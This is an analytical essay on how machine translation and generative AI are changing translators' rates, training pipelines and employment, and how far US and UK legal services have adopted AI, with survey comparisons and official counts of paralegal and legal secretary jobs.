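A Financial Times journalist who interviewed translators for a book gives the clearest figures on pay. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts in Spanish, English and Estonian, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

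Those are two people's accounts, but the Belgian survey is consistent with them. Agencies there paid freelancers an average of about €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, which is 40% less. These averages come from 90 and 40 respondents respectively. Most of them probably belonged to a professional association, whose members tend to charge more than other translators. Agencies also took discounts for repeated text in 81% of the post-editing arrangements, so actual pay was often lower than the quoted rate.

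Agencies justify the lower rate by saying that the machine has already done most of the work, but many translators disagree. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough checking was "two or three times harder than pure translation work". The editor has to study the source and the draft at the same time, and mistakes are harder to spot in a fluent draft. The lower rate also pushes the editor to hurry and so makes errors easier to miss, yet the client still expects a clean text. Čermoch called the job tedious and said it had lost the parts he loved.

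Sakamoto and colleagues found some support for this in the UK. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, translators who did more post-editing thought their pay less fair, felt less suited to the job and were less engaged with their agencies and clients. The link could partly run in reverse, since translators who cannot find better work probably accept more post-editing. Post-editing still made up only 23.5% of respondents' work on average in 2024, although nearly a fifth of them spent more than half their time on it.

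Post-editing can pay as well as checking human translations. In Switzerland, freelancers who sold post-editing to direct clients usually charged by the hour and earned an average of CHF 94, compared with CHF 90 for checking human translations. Belgian freelancers mostly got the work through agencies, which paid by the word. In Belgium, 49% of respondents were dissatisfied with their income, against 27% in Switzerland. Swiss translators also had more experience and worked in a richer market, so the way they charge explains only part of the gap. With hourly billing, the client pays for the extra time needed to fix a bad draft but also keeps the savings from a good one. As drafts improve, translators can therefore end up billing fewer hours even if their hourly rate holds.

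Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts this replacement when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. Refusal was already common before chatbots. In the 2022 French survey, 57% of respondents turned post-editing down because they found it dull or badly paid. The newspaper also reports that more companies are dropping the human check as they grow satisfied with raw machine output. An experienced translator who holds out for a better post-editing rate may therefore find that the client no longer wants an editor.

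### How much faster the work has to go

If the rate per word halves, a translator must handle twice as many words an hour to earn the same. Someone who translates 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $50 an hour. If the rate falls to 5 cents and working from a machine draft makes her 60% faster, she translates 800 words an hour and earns $40, which is 20% less.

The table makes the same calculation for the three cuts above, at two assumed gains in speed.

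| Cut in the rate | Where | Speed needed to earn the same | Earnings if 60% faster | Earnings if 30% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Belgian agencies, average | 1.7 times | −4% | −22% |
| 50% | Legal, financial and academic texts | 2 times | −20% | −35% |
| 70% | Television subtitles | 3.3 times | −52% | −61% |

The subtitling rate is the most demanding. To earn $30 an hour at $5 per minute, a subtitler had to finish six minutes of video an hour. At $1.50, the same subtitler has to finish 20 minutes, and watching that much video once takes a third of the hour.

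Unpaid work makes a rate cut harder to make up for. Suppose the first translator spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week translating and 10 on emails, quotes and invoices. She translates 15,000 words and earns $1,500. After the cut she needs 30,000 words to earn the same, and if each job is as long as before, she has twice as many jobs and 20 hours of paperwork. That leaves 20 hours to edit 30,000 words, or 1,500 an hour, which is three times her old speed rather than twice. Longer jobs would reduce the paperwork. She also has to find clients for the extra 15,000 words every week, while many of her colleagues are trying to do the same.

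Cheap machine translation can lower rates even when a client doesn't use it. Pan Ting, one of four Chinese translators interviewed in 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("The narrow road for young translators"), said AI doesn't necessarily work well but gives customers an argument for paying less. The article reports that top rates for written work used to be 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, and that most clients will now pay 150 to 200. From 2024 the agencies Pan worked with lowered their prices in steps, stopped paying for repeated words and began sending her machine drafts to correct, which paid less but took about as much effort.

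The four translators don't blame AI for everything. The pandemic has so far done more damage than AI to a small translation company whose founder goes by Anna. Its yearly revenue halved in 2020, from between 700,000 and 800,000 yuan, when the pandemic stopped international meetings. Foreign companies then cut back in China, so conference work never fully returned. But revenue has held at 600,000 to 700,000 yuan since 2023, after Anna concentrated on medical work and gave up most cheap written translation.

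### What large employers say

Employers know how many translators they have, so their figures don't suffer from self-selection. But those figures depend on what each employer counts and why it reports them. The International Monetary Fund says it has gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50.

Faster work alone cannot explain a cut that large. If software made everyone who stayed 60% more productive, 50 people would do the work of 80. The work of the other 120 must have gone to machines with no human editor or to outside contractors, or the Fund must have stopped ordering it. Only the first is clearly displacement by AI. AI also played a part if contractors are now post-editing machine output at lower rates, but people still do that work and the Fund's count leaves them out. The figure also combines translators with interpreters, whose numbers may have changed for other reasons, such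 as fewer multilingual meetings or greater use of freelancers. The figure is strong evidence that a large institution can run with far fewer language staff, but it is less clear from it how much of the missing work AI now does.

Bowker and Rodrigues note that Canada's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, announced in 2025 that it would cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. That is between 5% and 6% a year. If its staff are as senior as the Quebec respondents, almost half of whom have more than 20 years' experience, it could make much of the cut by not replacing people who retire. The union for federal professionals attacked the plan as a threat to French. The plan also reflects a budget and a guess about future software, so it does not show how much work machines have already taken.

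The European Union's institutions, by contrast, are recruiting. The European Parliament held a careers event in Dublin in October 2026 to attract English translators. The Irish Times' *The focus is finding people from Ireland* (2026) predicted that recruitment would be difficult because Irish pupils are the least likely in the EU to study two or more foreign languages. Brexit is another cause, since the institutions normally hire citizens of member states and lost most of their supply of native English speakers when Britain left. They would need to recruit in Ireland even if they wanted fewer English translators than before. Hiring for one language is also weak evidence about the total number of translators, since a department could hire ten people for English while leaving thirty other posts empty.

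In-house staff numbers may be slow to show displacement because an organisation that uses both employees and freelancers may cut the freelancers first, as Bowker and Rodrigues point out.

### Where human work is holding up

Anna now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of interpreting, compared with 3,500 before she founded her company in 2017. She said clients still hire human interpreters for confidential meetings, business negotiations and expert discussions with a lot of back-and-forth, while AI subtitles are good enough for a speaker reading out slides. But she estimates that AI has cut interpreting orders by at least 20%. Drug approvals and foreign inspections keep medical translation steady. Pan has a similar advantage in patent work, because the texts contain trade secrets that she won't entrust to AI.

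Book publishers have also kept their human translators. Peng Tianyang, the head of a Beijing translation school, said no reputable publisher would directly publish a machine-translated manuscript. Publishers could still hire a person to correct a machine draft, and pay a lower fee. The fee committee of Germany's association of literary translators, VdÜ (2026), calls the whole profession acutely endangered. It also says that copyright reforms since 2002 have failed to strengthen creative workers as legislators intended, so low fees for literary translators predate generative AI. Book translators can keep getting commissions and still struggle to make a living.

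The same difficulty arises in entertainment. Bowker and Rodrigues cite ELIS 2026 as evidence that business increased in entertainment, arts and culture, the broad sector in which Čermoch's agency cut its rate by 70%. The amount of subtitled video can grow while pay per minute falls.

The best-known contrary evidence is the Chinese industry report that Peng cited, in which the number of practitioners was still growing by about 61,000 a year even though the industry's output shrank in 2025. That would mean lower average earnings, unless the technology companies missing from the output figure pay a lot of translators. In 樊's account of the talk, 73% of buyers still wanted in-person interpreting, 60% wanted written translation and 52.4% wanted AI translation. These percentages count buyers, not how much they buy, so a company that cut its contracts from fifty a year to one would still be in the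 60%. Peng trains translators for a living, which may colour his view that the profession is far from a life-or-death crisis.

Some language professionals are moving into related jobs. CIOL lists terminology work, cultural advice, project management and controlling the risks of AI-written text among the growing roles for linguists. Its members also tended to think high-level language skills would stay important. When Hebblethwaite asked them in another poll whether AI would reduce the importance of these skills (0) or leave them important (100), the median answer was 67.5. Translation companies can also supply data for training and testing AI. Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* (2026) puts this market at about $9.3 billion, although only part of it involves language work. Moving into these areas can preserve a translator's income, but demand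 for translation has still fallen.

### How beginners get in

New translators used to learn on simple texts, such as routine letters and product descriptions, which clients now give to machines first. The share of ELIS respondents with less than two years' experience who saw translation as a viable career fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025. Beginners are a small part of the sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But their doubts probably affect the future supply of translators more than the doubts of people near retirement, because beginners have the least invested in the profession and the most years ahead of them.

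The Chinese translators describe how it has become harder for beginners to reach well-paid work. In 2019 a beginner could get 80 to 120 yuan per thousand characters, and now offers of 30 or 40 are common. For important meetings, clients choose interpreters with five or ten years of projects, and the small events where a novice could build that record have moved to AI subtitles or pay 300 to 500 yuan a day. Newcomers can still find low-paid work correcting machine drafts, so less experienced people can replace veterans even while beginners are shut out of the well-paid jobs. Correcting drafts doesn't lead to those jobs, because the clients want a record of projects.

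Experienced translators may also be less willing to train students. In the Quebec survey, 48 people were in a position to supervise student placements. Of these, 13 were no longer willing because of AI tools, 10 were less willing, 18 felt the same and 7 were more willing. The sample is small, but placements matter in Quebec because graduates can qualify for the title of certified translator through their degree only if it includes one.

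The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced in 2025 that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. Many commentators blamed AI, according to 樊. But weaker demand for translators can't be the whole explanation, because the institute is also closing its programmes in subjects such as international policy and nuclear nonproliferation. Graduate schools of this kind also depend on students who can pay high fees, many of them from abroad. AI may have made a struggling school harder to save by putting off applicants for its most famous courses. Enrolment figures by subject would help to show whether it did, since AI is a more likely cause if the translation courses shrank much faster than the rest after 2022.

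The University of Ottawa suspended translation programmes in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. That is too soon for ChatGPT to have been the main reason, although neural machine translation may have been. In Britain, language departments are closing as fewer people study languages at school and university. CIOL says that interest is stronger in multilingual parts of the world and that English-speaking countries are the exception. AI translation is available almost everywhere, so a decline concentrated in English-speaking countries must have another major cause, most likely the belief that English is enough.

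The programmes that remain are changing what they teach. *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) revised the standard for European master's degrees in translation because of LLMs and neural MT, only four years after the last update. The new version puts more weight on technology but presents linguistic, cultural and ethical skills as what sets graduates apart. Senior translators say they learned these skills on the job, over years of translating ordinary texts, and a university can only partly replace that practice. If too few beginners get that practice, agencies and institutions could run short of people who can catch a machine's mistakes when the present generation retires, even though there are too many translators for the work available now.

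## How far legal services have adopted AI

Most people in US legal jobs now use AI, but survey figures from late 2025 and 2026 range from 41% to 89%. The low figures are mostly the share of firms that have officially adopted a tool, and the high ones are the share of people who have used one at all. Far fewer firms have reorganised their work around AI, the step that probably matters most for support staff.

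### How many people use it

The best independent figures come from a national online survey of US workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that 17% of people in legal occupations answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in the third quarter of 2024. The share reached 67% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 53% by the second quarter of 2026. The Walmart Foundation, a Harvard Business School institute and two research funders paid for the work, none of which sells legal software.

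The drop in 2026 may not be real. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survey identifies the occupations of about 3,500 workers a quarter. Legal jobs are about 1% of US employment, so each quarter's figure is probably based on fewer than 40 people and could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. The average of the last four quarters, 61%, is more reliable. By comparison, 45% of all US workers used generative AI for work in May 2026. The legal group combines lawyers with paralegals, and the survey misses AI that people don't notice because it is built into other software.

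The share of Texas lawyers using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). The American Bar Association's 2024 survey of 512 lawyers in private practice also put AI use at 30%, up from 11% a year earlier. The questionnaire never defined AI, according to LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). Another 40% of the lawyers could not say whether their firm used it, so the true share may have been higher.

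Companies that sell to lawyers report higher figures. Bloomberg Law, which sells legal research and news, found that 83% of more than 700 lawyers used AI at work (*83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag*, 2026). Clio, which sells billing and case-management software to law firms, reports 71% for lawyers practising alone and 75% for small firms (*Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*). In Britain and Ireland, Clio found that 89% of more than 500 legal professionals used AI "in some capacity", according to the Law Gazette.

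Loose wording such as "in some capacity" explains much of the gap between survey results. In 2024, when the bar association found 30% adoption and the national survey found less than 20%, Clio reported that 79% of legal professionals had adopted AI "to some extent". Of those, 34% described their use as minimal and only 8% as universal, according to Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI*. The choice of respondents also affects the results. Of the nearly 3,000 people in Clio's small-firm survey, 1,202 were its own customers (Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*). For example, if 90% of the customers and 60% of the others used AI, the survey would show 72%.

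### Firms that have bought AI and firms that have changed

A lawyer who pastes an email into ChatGPT counts as a user even if the firm has never bought an AI tool, so personal use can be higher than firm adoption. In autumn 2025, 8am, another seller of legal software, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals about both. It found that 69% personally used generative AI for work, but only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose tools and 34% had adopted tools made for law, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Most respondents worked in very small firms, and 45% were in solo practices.

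Thomson Reuters, which sells the CoCounsel legal assistant, asked whether organisations used generative AI. Its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives 41% for law firms and 47% for companies' legal departments. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) reported 26% for legal organisations as a whole the year before. The company drew its respondents from its own lists and kept only people familiar with AI, which should push the figures up. They are still among the lowest adoption figures, so whether a survey asks about the firm or the person seems to matter more than who paid for it.

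Nearly all large law firms have bought legal AI tools. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology said they used such tools in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). But firms could choose which questions to answer, and a smaller share of lawyers used the AI tools than used older software such as electronic billing. The International Legal Technology Association surveyed nearly 600 firms in 2025 and found that 80% were "using or exploring" generative AI, mostly in pilots, according to Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*.

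The US Census Bureau asks the strictest question, whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, but it now asks about AI used in "any business function". In early May 2026, 19.8% of US businesses said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau groups law firms with accountants, engineers and consultants, so its sector figures don't show how law firms compare.

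| Survey | Who answered | What counts as a yes | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | US legal workers | Using generative AI for the job | 53% to 67% since mid-2025 | Foundations and research funders |
| State Bar of Texas | Texas lawyers | Using AI | 62% | Lawyers' professional body |
| Bloomberg Law | US lawyers | Using AI at work | 83% | Seller of legal research |
| 8am, in LawSites | Mostly very small firms | Using generative AI personally for work | 69% | Seller of legal software |
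| 8am, in LawSites | The same people | The firm has general-purpose AI tools | 46% | Seller of legal software |
| Thomson Reuters | Law firms in many countries | The organisation uses generative AI | 41% | Seller of legal software |
| Census Bureau | All US businesses | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% | Government |

None of these surveys measures whether firms have changed who does what. Thomson Reuters comes closest by asking whether generative AI is central to people's daily work. In 2025, 15% of its law firm respondents said it was. Across all the professions it surveys, the share rose by three percentage points over the next year.

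Some evidence suggests that this kind of change leads to job cuts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering businesses of every kind, found that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. Reductions were more common in firms that used AI across more business functions and spent more on changing their operations. After accounting for those two factors, the paper found no significant link between cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. A law firm where everyone uses a chatbot but nobody has redesigned the work may therefore keep the same staff for some time. This is a correlation across the whole economy, though, and law firms may not follow it.

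### Which tasks, and who does them

The tasks lawyers give to AI overlap heavily with paralegals' work. Among the legal professionals in Thomson Reuters' survey who used generative AI, 80% used it for legal research, 74% for reviewing documents and 73% for summarising them. Fewer used it to draft briefs or memos (59%), correspondence (55%) and contracts (49%). Some of 8am's respondents used it to build chronologies from emails, documents and handwritten notes, a typical paralegal task.

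Adoption lagged in client intake, where staff take down a new client's details and the facts of the problem. Law360's 2025 *AI Survey* found that 72% of lawyers had no plans to use generative AI for intake, and 55% had none for reviewing contracts. The contract review figure is probably out of date, because the tools have improved since then and legal AI products now advertise contract review as a main feature. Firms may be slower to hand over intake, which is mostly conversation with worried people.

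AI companies' usage data, such as the 0.3% of Claude conversations assigned to legal research, probably undercount legal work, because the software that sorts conversations into tasks has no information on the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that this pushes conversations into generic categories. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that official descriptions list only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. If a paralegal asked ChatGPT to tidy up a letter to a client, the conversation would probably be put in that category rather than counted as legal work.

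Paralegals' own use of the tools is harder to measure, because the bar associations, Law360 and Bloomberg Law mostly survey lawyers. 8am included support staff, and paralegals made up 24% of its respondents, but the published 69% combines everyone. The other respondents made up 76%, so that figure would be possible whether every paralegal used AI or none did. When asked whom firms most wanted to train in AI, respondents named paralegals (39%) more often than partners (30%) or junior lawyers, known as associates (26%). This suggests that many small firms expect paralegals to run the tools, although a solo lawyer has no associates to train.

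Legal secretaries probably use AI less than their high exposure scores imply. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found this pattern in clerical and administrative jobs generally, and suggested that limited technical skills and rules on confidential data could explain it. Software costs may also prevent support staff from getting the best tools. Law360 calls legal AI "high-priced" in *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow*, and a firm that can afford only some licences has reason to give them to those who bill at the highest rates. Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, the most common tool, and 30% use Thomson Reuters' legal tools.

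### Hourly billing

Law firms that bill by the hour have a reason not to save time, because doing the same work in fewer hours earns them less unless they find more work. In the bar association's 2024 survey, 67% of firms billed by the hour, according to the ABA Journal.

The following example uses invented times and rates. A lawyer who bills $400 an hour needs a research memo, and the firm's paralegal bills $150 an hour.

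| Who writes the memo | Lawyer's time | Paralegal's time | Bill at hourly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal without AI | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | $283 |
| Paralegal with AI | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | $196 |
| Lawyer with AI | 25 minutes | None | $167 |

The lawyer spends 20 minutes explaining the task to a paralegal and reviewing the memo, or 25 minutes instructing the AI software and checking its answer. A client billed by the hour does best if the lawyer works alone with AI, which cuts the bill by 41%. Hourly billing therefore gives the firm a reason to keep the paralegal on the job, at least until clients object.

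With a fixed fee of $283, the firm keeps whatever it saves, and whether it should use a paralegal depends on how busy the lawyer is. Working alone takes her five minutes longer than using a paralegal with AI. If she has more work than she can handle, those five minutes are worth $33 in other billing, while 25 minutes of the paralegal's time costs the firm about $17 at $40 an hour in pay and benefits, so keeping the paralegal is cheaper. If the lawyer has a free afternoon, she may as well write the memo herself. A paralegal who keeps the work still spends 58% less time on each memo, and needs 2.4 times as many memos to fill the same hours.

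Clio found that 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not changed how they charge to account for AI, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), which warns that saved time can then act as an unplanned discount. So far, lawyers' billable time doesn't seem to be shrinking. In Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), the average lawyer billed 39% of an eight-hour day in 2025, with 42% projected for 2026. Lawyers may be using the saved time to take on more clients, which would help support staff too, or to do and bill for work they used to give to paralegals. Data on paralegals' billed hours would help show which is happening.

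### Pressure from clients

Small firms feel little pressure to charge less. Only 6% of 8am's respondents said clients were asking for price cuts because of AI. Clients often don't know their lawyer uses AI. Clio found that 7% of clients in Britain and Ireland recalled being told. In Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026), four in ten law firm respondents said their firm didn't disclose lawyers' AI use on bills at all.

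Large companies are more demanding, although their instructions conflict. About two-thirds of the corporate respondents in Thomson Reuters' survey thought their outside firms should use AI, but fewer than 20% required it, and 41% of law firms had been told to use AI by some clients and not to use it by others. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that 70% of in-house lawyers expected AI to make their outside firms more productive, but only 6% thought most of their firms delivered those gains.

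A dissatisfied company can also do its legal work itself. In January 2026 the telecoms company AT&T launched LegalEdge, an in-house unit of about 38 people built around AI. According to LawFuel, the unit has since taken over thousands of hours of work from law firms. AT&T also plans to cut its list of national law firms from about 30 to 18–20.

These changes are small for now. Even 10,000 hours is only what about five junior lawyers bill in a year, and a shorter list of law firms mainly moves work from some firms to others. But when companies move work in-house, law firm paralegals can lose jobs even if their own firm hardly uses AI. They may find some of the same work in companies' legal departments, though a unit designed around AI presumably needs fewer paralegals.

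Individuals can use AI instead of hiring a law firm, as translation clients did with Google Translate. Clio reports that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question, and that 46% of consumers would consult it before contacting a lawyer. Some of these people would never have paid a lawyer, so lawyers lose less work than one might infer from these percentages. A few may become clients after a chatbot tells them they have a case.

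### Checking the output, and the courts

Courts can penalise lawyers who file AI's mistakes. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by those cases when the court questioned whether they existed. US federal court rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind any filing they sign, so blaming the software is not a defence.

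The problem has also affected larger firms and newer chatbots. Bloomberg Law reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for filing error-ridden documents. Many firms are poorly prepared to prevent this. In 8am's survey, 54% of respondents said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to, and only 9% said it enforced a written policy. Firms with more than 500 lawyers do better, having trained an average of 78% of them.

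The duty to check citations creates some work for paralegals, since firms often give this job to support staff. Confirming that 30 cited cases exist and support the argument would take two and a half hours at five minutes each. This work does little to protect paralegals' jobs, because software can already look up whether a case exists, and the lawyer usually makes the harder judgement of whether it supports the argument. The risk of sanctions also applies mainly to court filings. Courts don't fine firms for poor internal summaries or clumsy letters, so AI can spread through that work much faster.

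### What firms can measure

Few firms can tell whether AI has made them more productive, though they can count licences, logins and completed training courses. In Thomson Reuters' survey, only 18% of respondents said their organisation measured the return on its AI tools, and 40% didn't know whether it did. Organisations that measured it mostly looked at internal cost savings and how many employees used the tools. BARBRI, which sells legal training, reports a similar gap between introducing tools and measuring results in LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026).

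The costs of adoption are easier to see. Ropes & Gray, a large US firm, lets first-year associates count about 400 hours of AI training towards their annual target of roughly 1,900 hours. It does not charge clients for that time. Bloomberg Law reports that many firms sign only one-year contracts for AI software because better products keep appearing. These firms may have to retrain people whenever they switch.

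Clio has published the most favourable evidence on returns. It found that firms using its AI recorded 8.1% more revenue per lawyer than comparable firms without it, or about $1,800 a month. But firms that buy AI tools may already have been growing faster, and Clio has a commercial interest in the result. In its earlier survey of small firms, fewer than a third had increased revenue with AI.

Estimates of time saved are modest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates savings of 3.5% of all hours worked in legal occupations in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.4 hours in a 40-hour week. That figure has jumped between 2.6% and 6.2% since mid-2025, as expected with so few respondents. Responses to 8am's survey imply savings of about 2.5 hours a week per respondent, using the midpoint of each answer range and counting non-users as zero.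 Both estimates rely on people's guesses about their own time.

If paralegals saved 4% of their hours, the amount of work stayed the same and firms cut staff to match, about 15,000 of the 376,200 US paralegal jobs would disappear. This estimate could be too low, because AI users in the national survey report only how much longer their own work would have taken without AI. A lawyer who uses AI to write a draft she would otherwise have given to a paralegal may report no time saved, even though the paralegal has lost that work.

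## Paralegal and legal secretary jobs, vacancies and law-firm cuts

Two official US counts show no sharp fall in paralegal jobs up to 2025, but they differ by more than 15,000 on a single year's change, so a loss of that size would be hard to see. Legal secretaries have lost far more jobs, nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released. Most signs of trouble since then come from UK job advertisements and staff cuts at large law firms, both of which could have causes other than AI.

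### Counting US paralegals

| Who the count includes | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and the self-employed | 376,200 | 404,900 | +7.6% |
| Employees, from a survey of employers | 367,220 | 392,880 | +7.0% |
| Full-time employees, from a survey of households | 380,000 | 378,000 | −0.5% |

All these figures come originally from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 404,900 figure is from Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary* (2026) and the 367,220 figure is from Salary by Occupation (2026), both of which republish official pay and job data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted the 392,880 employees in May 2025. The household figures are from *Employed full time* (2026), a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database.

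The Bureau bases the wider count mainly on the survey of employers, so the top two rows are not independent evidence. In effect, one survey shows 7% growth in a year and another shows no growth.

The 7% growth in paralegal jobs looks too fast. The employer survey pools about three years of responses, so only about a third are new each year. If the Bureau simply averaged them, the newest third would need to show about 21% more paralegals than the third it replaced. The Bureau's method is more complicated, but the jump may still partly reflect which employers happened to respond.

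The household survey has too few respondents to give reliable yearly figures. It shows 370,000 full-time paralegals in 2017, 413,000 in 2018 and 364,000 in 2019, and those swings are too large to be real. Three-year averages are more reliable, and they rose 3%, from 364,000 in 2020–2022 to 376,000 in 2023–2025. Paralegal employment was most likely flat or growing slowly up to 2025.

The number of paralegals per 100 employed lawyers also rose in the survey of employers, from 49 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. It should have fallen if AI were letting lawyers do without paralegals. In May 2016 it was 45, according to Bureau figures that the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions republished.

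Paralegals' median pay rose by 3.1% between 2024 and 2025, to $62,890, about the same as the 3.0% for all workers, while lawyers' median pay rose by 5.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI could have widened the gap by making lawyers' remaining work more valuable and paralegals' work less so, but a single busy year for law firms could also have done it. Wagedex calculates that paralegals' median pay fell by 4.7% after inflation between 2015 and 2025. Much of that fall came in 2022, when prices rose quickly and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November.

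### Legal secretaries

Legal secretaries show what a shrinking support occupation looks like in the same statistics.

| Year | Legal secretaries in the US | Average change a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 259,010 | |
| 2007 | 266,180 | +0.5% |
| 2011 | 220,680 | −4.6% |
| 2020 | 160,950 | −3.4% |
| 2023 | 152,790 | −1.7% |
| 2025 | 156,280 | +1.1% |

The counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* for 2002, May 2007, May 2011 and May 2023, and from the Bureau's May 2020 figures and May 2025 release.

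The number of legal secretaries fell by 105,000, or 40%, between 2007 and 2020. The usual explanations are that lawyers started typing their own documents, courts moved filing online, and firms assigned more lawyers to each secretary. None of these involves generative AI. If the rate of decline from 2011 to 2020 had continued, about 135,000 legal secretaries would have been left in 2025, but the actual number was 21,000 higher.

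The rise of 3,490 since 2023 is too small to count as a recovery, because the Bureau puts the standard error of its 2023 count at 2.1%, so the true number could easily have been 6,000 higher or lower. But there is no sign that LLMs sped up the decline before mid-2025. Perhaps the jobs easiest to cut had already gone, leaving secretaries who manage calendars and deadlines and deal with difficult partners.

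Legal secretaries' real pay has fallen along with their numbers. Their median hourly wage rose from $23.55 in 2020 to $26.72 in 2025, which is a fall of about 10% after inflation. It did recover somewhat between 2023 and 2025, rising about 4% after inflation. The accounting clerks that Autor and Thompson studied, by contrast, became fewer but better paid.

### Record employment in the legal industry

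The newest US figures cover the whole legal sector rather than particular occupations. The sector added 2,400 jobs in October 2026 and reached a record high (Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*). September was its sixth straight month of growth (Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth*). When the July data came out, a recruiter also described the market as strong (Law360's *Legal Services Hiring Is 'Firing On All Cylinders,' Recruiter Says*).

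These totals include lawyers, so support staff could be losing jobs while industry employment sets records. Legal services employed 1,208,100 people in December 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees, Legal Services* (2026). About 305,000 people in the industry are paralegals, and about 124,000 were legal secretaries in 2023, so the two groups make up a little over a third of the workforce. If firms hired 15,000 lawyers in a year and cut 10,000 paralegals and secretaries, industry employment would rise by 5,000, to a new record, while support staff fell by 2.3%.

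The industry total also leaves out the roughly 88,000 paralegals who work elsewhere, mostly in government and in companies' legal departments, so it would not reflect job cuts there.

The occupational data also predate the tools most likely to affect these jobs. The latest count of paralegals is from 2025, and the big AI companies launched their legal products only in 2026.

### The earlier scare over document-review software

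Earlier software also raised fears for paralegals' jobs. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, which in a large dispute means searching hundreds of thousands of emails. In the early 2010s, firms began using software that learns from examples. Lawyers mark a sample of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, the software scores the rest, and people read only those with high scores. Commentators predicted that this would eliminate much of the work of paralegals and junior lawyers.

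The number of paralegals kept growing. In FRED's household series, full-time paralegals averaged 318,000 in 2009–2011 and 376,000 in 2023–2025, a rise of 18% over 14 years, about as fast as US employment as a whole. Growth was slower than in the nine years before the software spread, when the average rose by 29%. The software may have caused some of the slowdown, and the long effect of the 2008 recession on law firms must have caused some too.

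The survey of employers shows paralegal jobs growing 42%, from 277,310 in May 2016 to 392,880 in May 2025, while the household survey shows only 8% growth over the same years. Job titles may explain part of the gap. Many firms call their secretaries "legal assistants", a term that also appears in the official name of the paralegal occupation, so retitling a secretary can move a job from one count to the other without any hiring. That would overstate both the growth in paralegals and the decline in secretaries.

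Paralegal employment has grown faster than official forecasters expected. They projected that the 285,600 jobs of 2016 would grow by 15% in ten years, according to *Paralegal Studies*, an Athens Technical College course page. That would have meant about 328,000 jobs by 2026, but the comparable count was already 404,900 in 2025.

The prediction failed partly because people kept producing more documents. In a hypothetical case with a million documents, a reviewer who reads 50 an hour needs 20,000 hours. Software that leaves a fifth of them for a person to read cuts that to 4,000 hours, but if the next case has five million documents, the review takes 20,000 hours again. Also, junior and temporary lawyers did much of the reading, so less paralegal work was at risk than people supposed.

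Document-review software did one task, and only in litigation. An LLM can also research, summarise, draft and build chronologies, which leaves fewer text tasks for a displaced paralegal to move to. The document-review case is good evidence that an occupation need not shrink when it loses one task, but much weaker evidence about losing several at once.

### The fall in UK vacancies

The most alarming figure for paralegals comes from Britain, where paralegal listings on the job site Adzuna fell by 61% between August 2023 and mid-2026, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). GenieAI, a legal technology company, did the analysis and blames generative AI for the fall. The company benefits if law firms believe that AI can do a paralegal's work, so the figure needs checking against other data.

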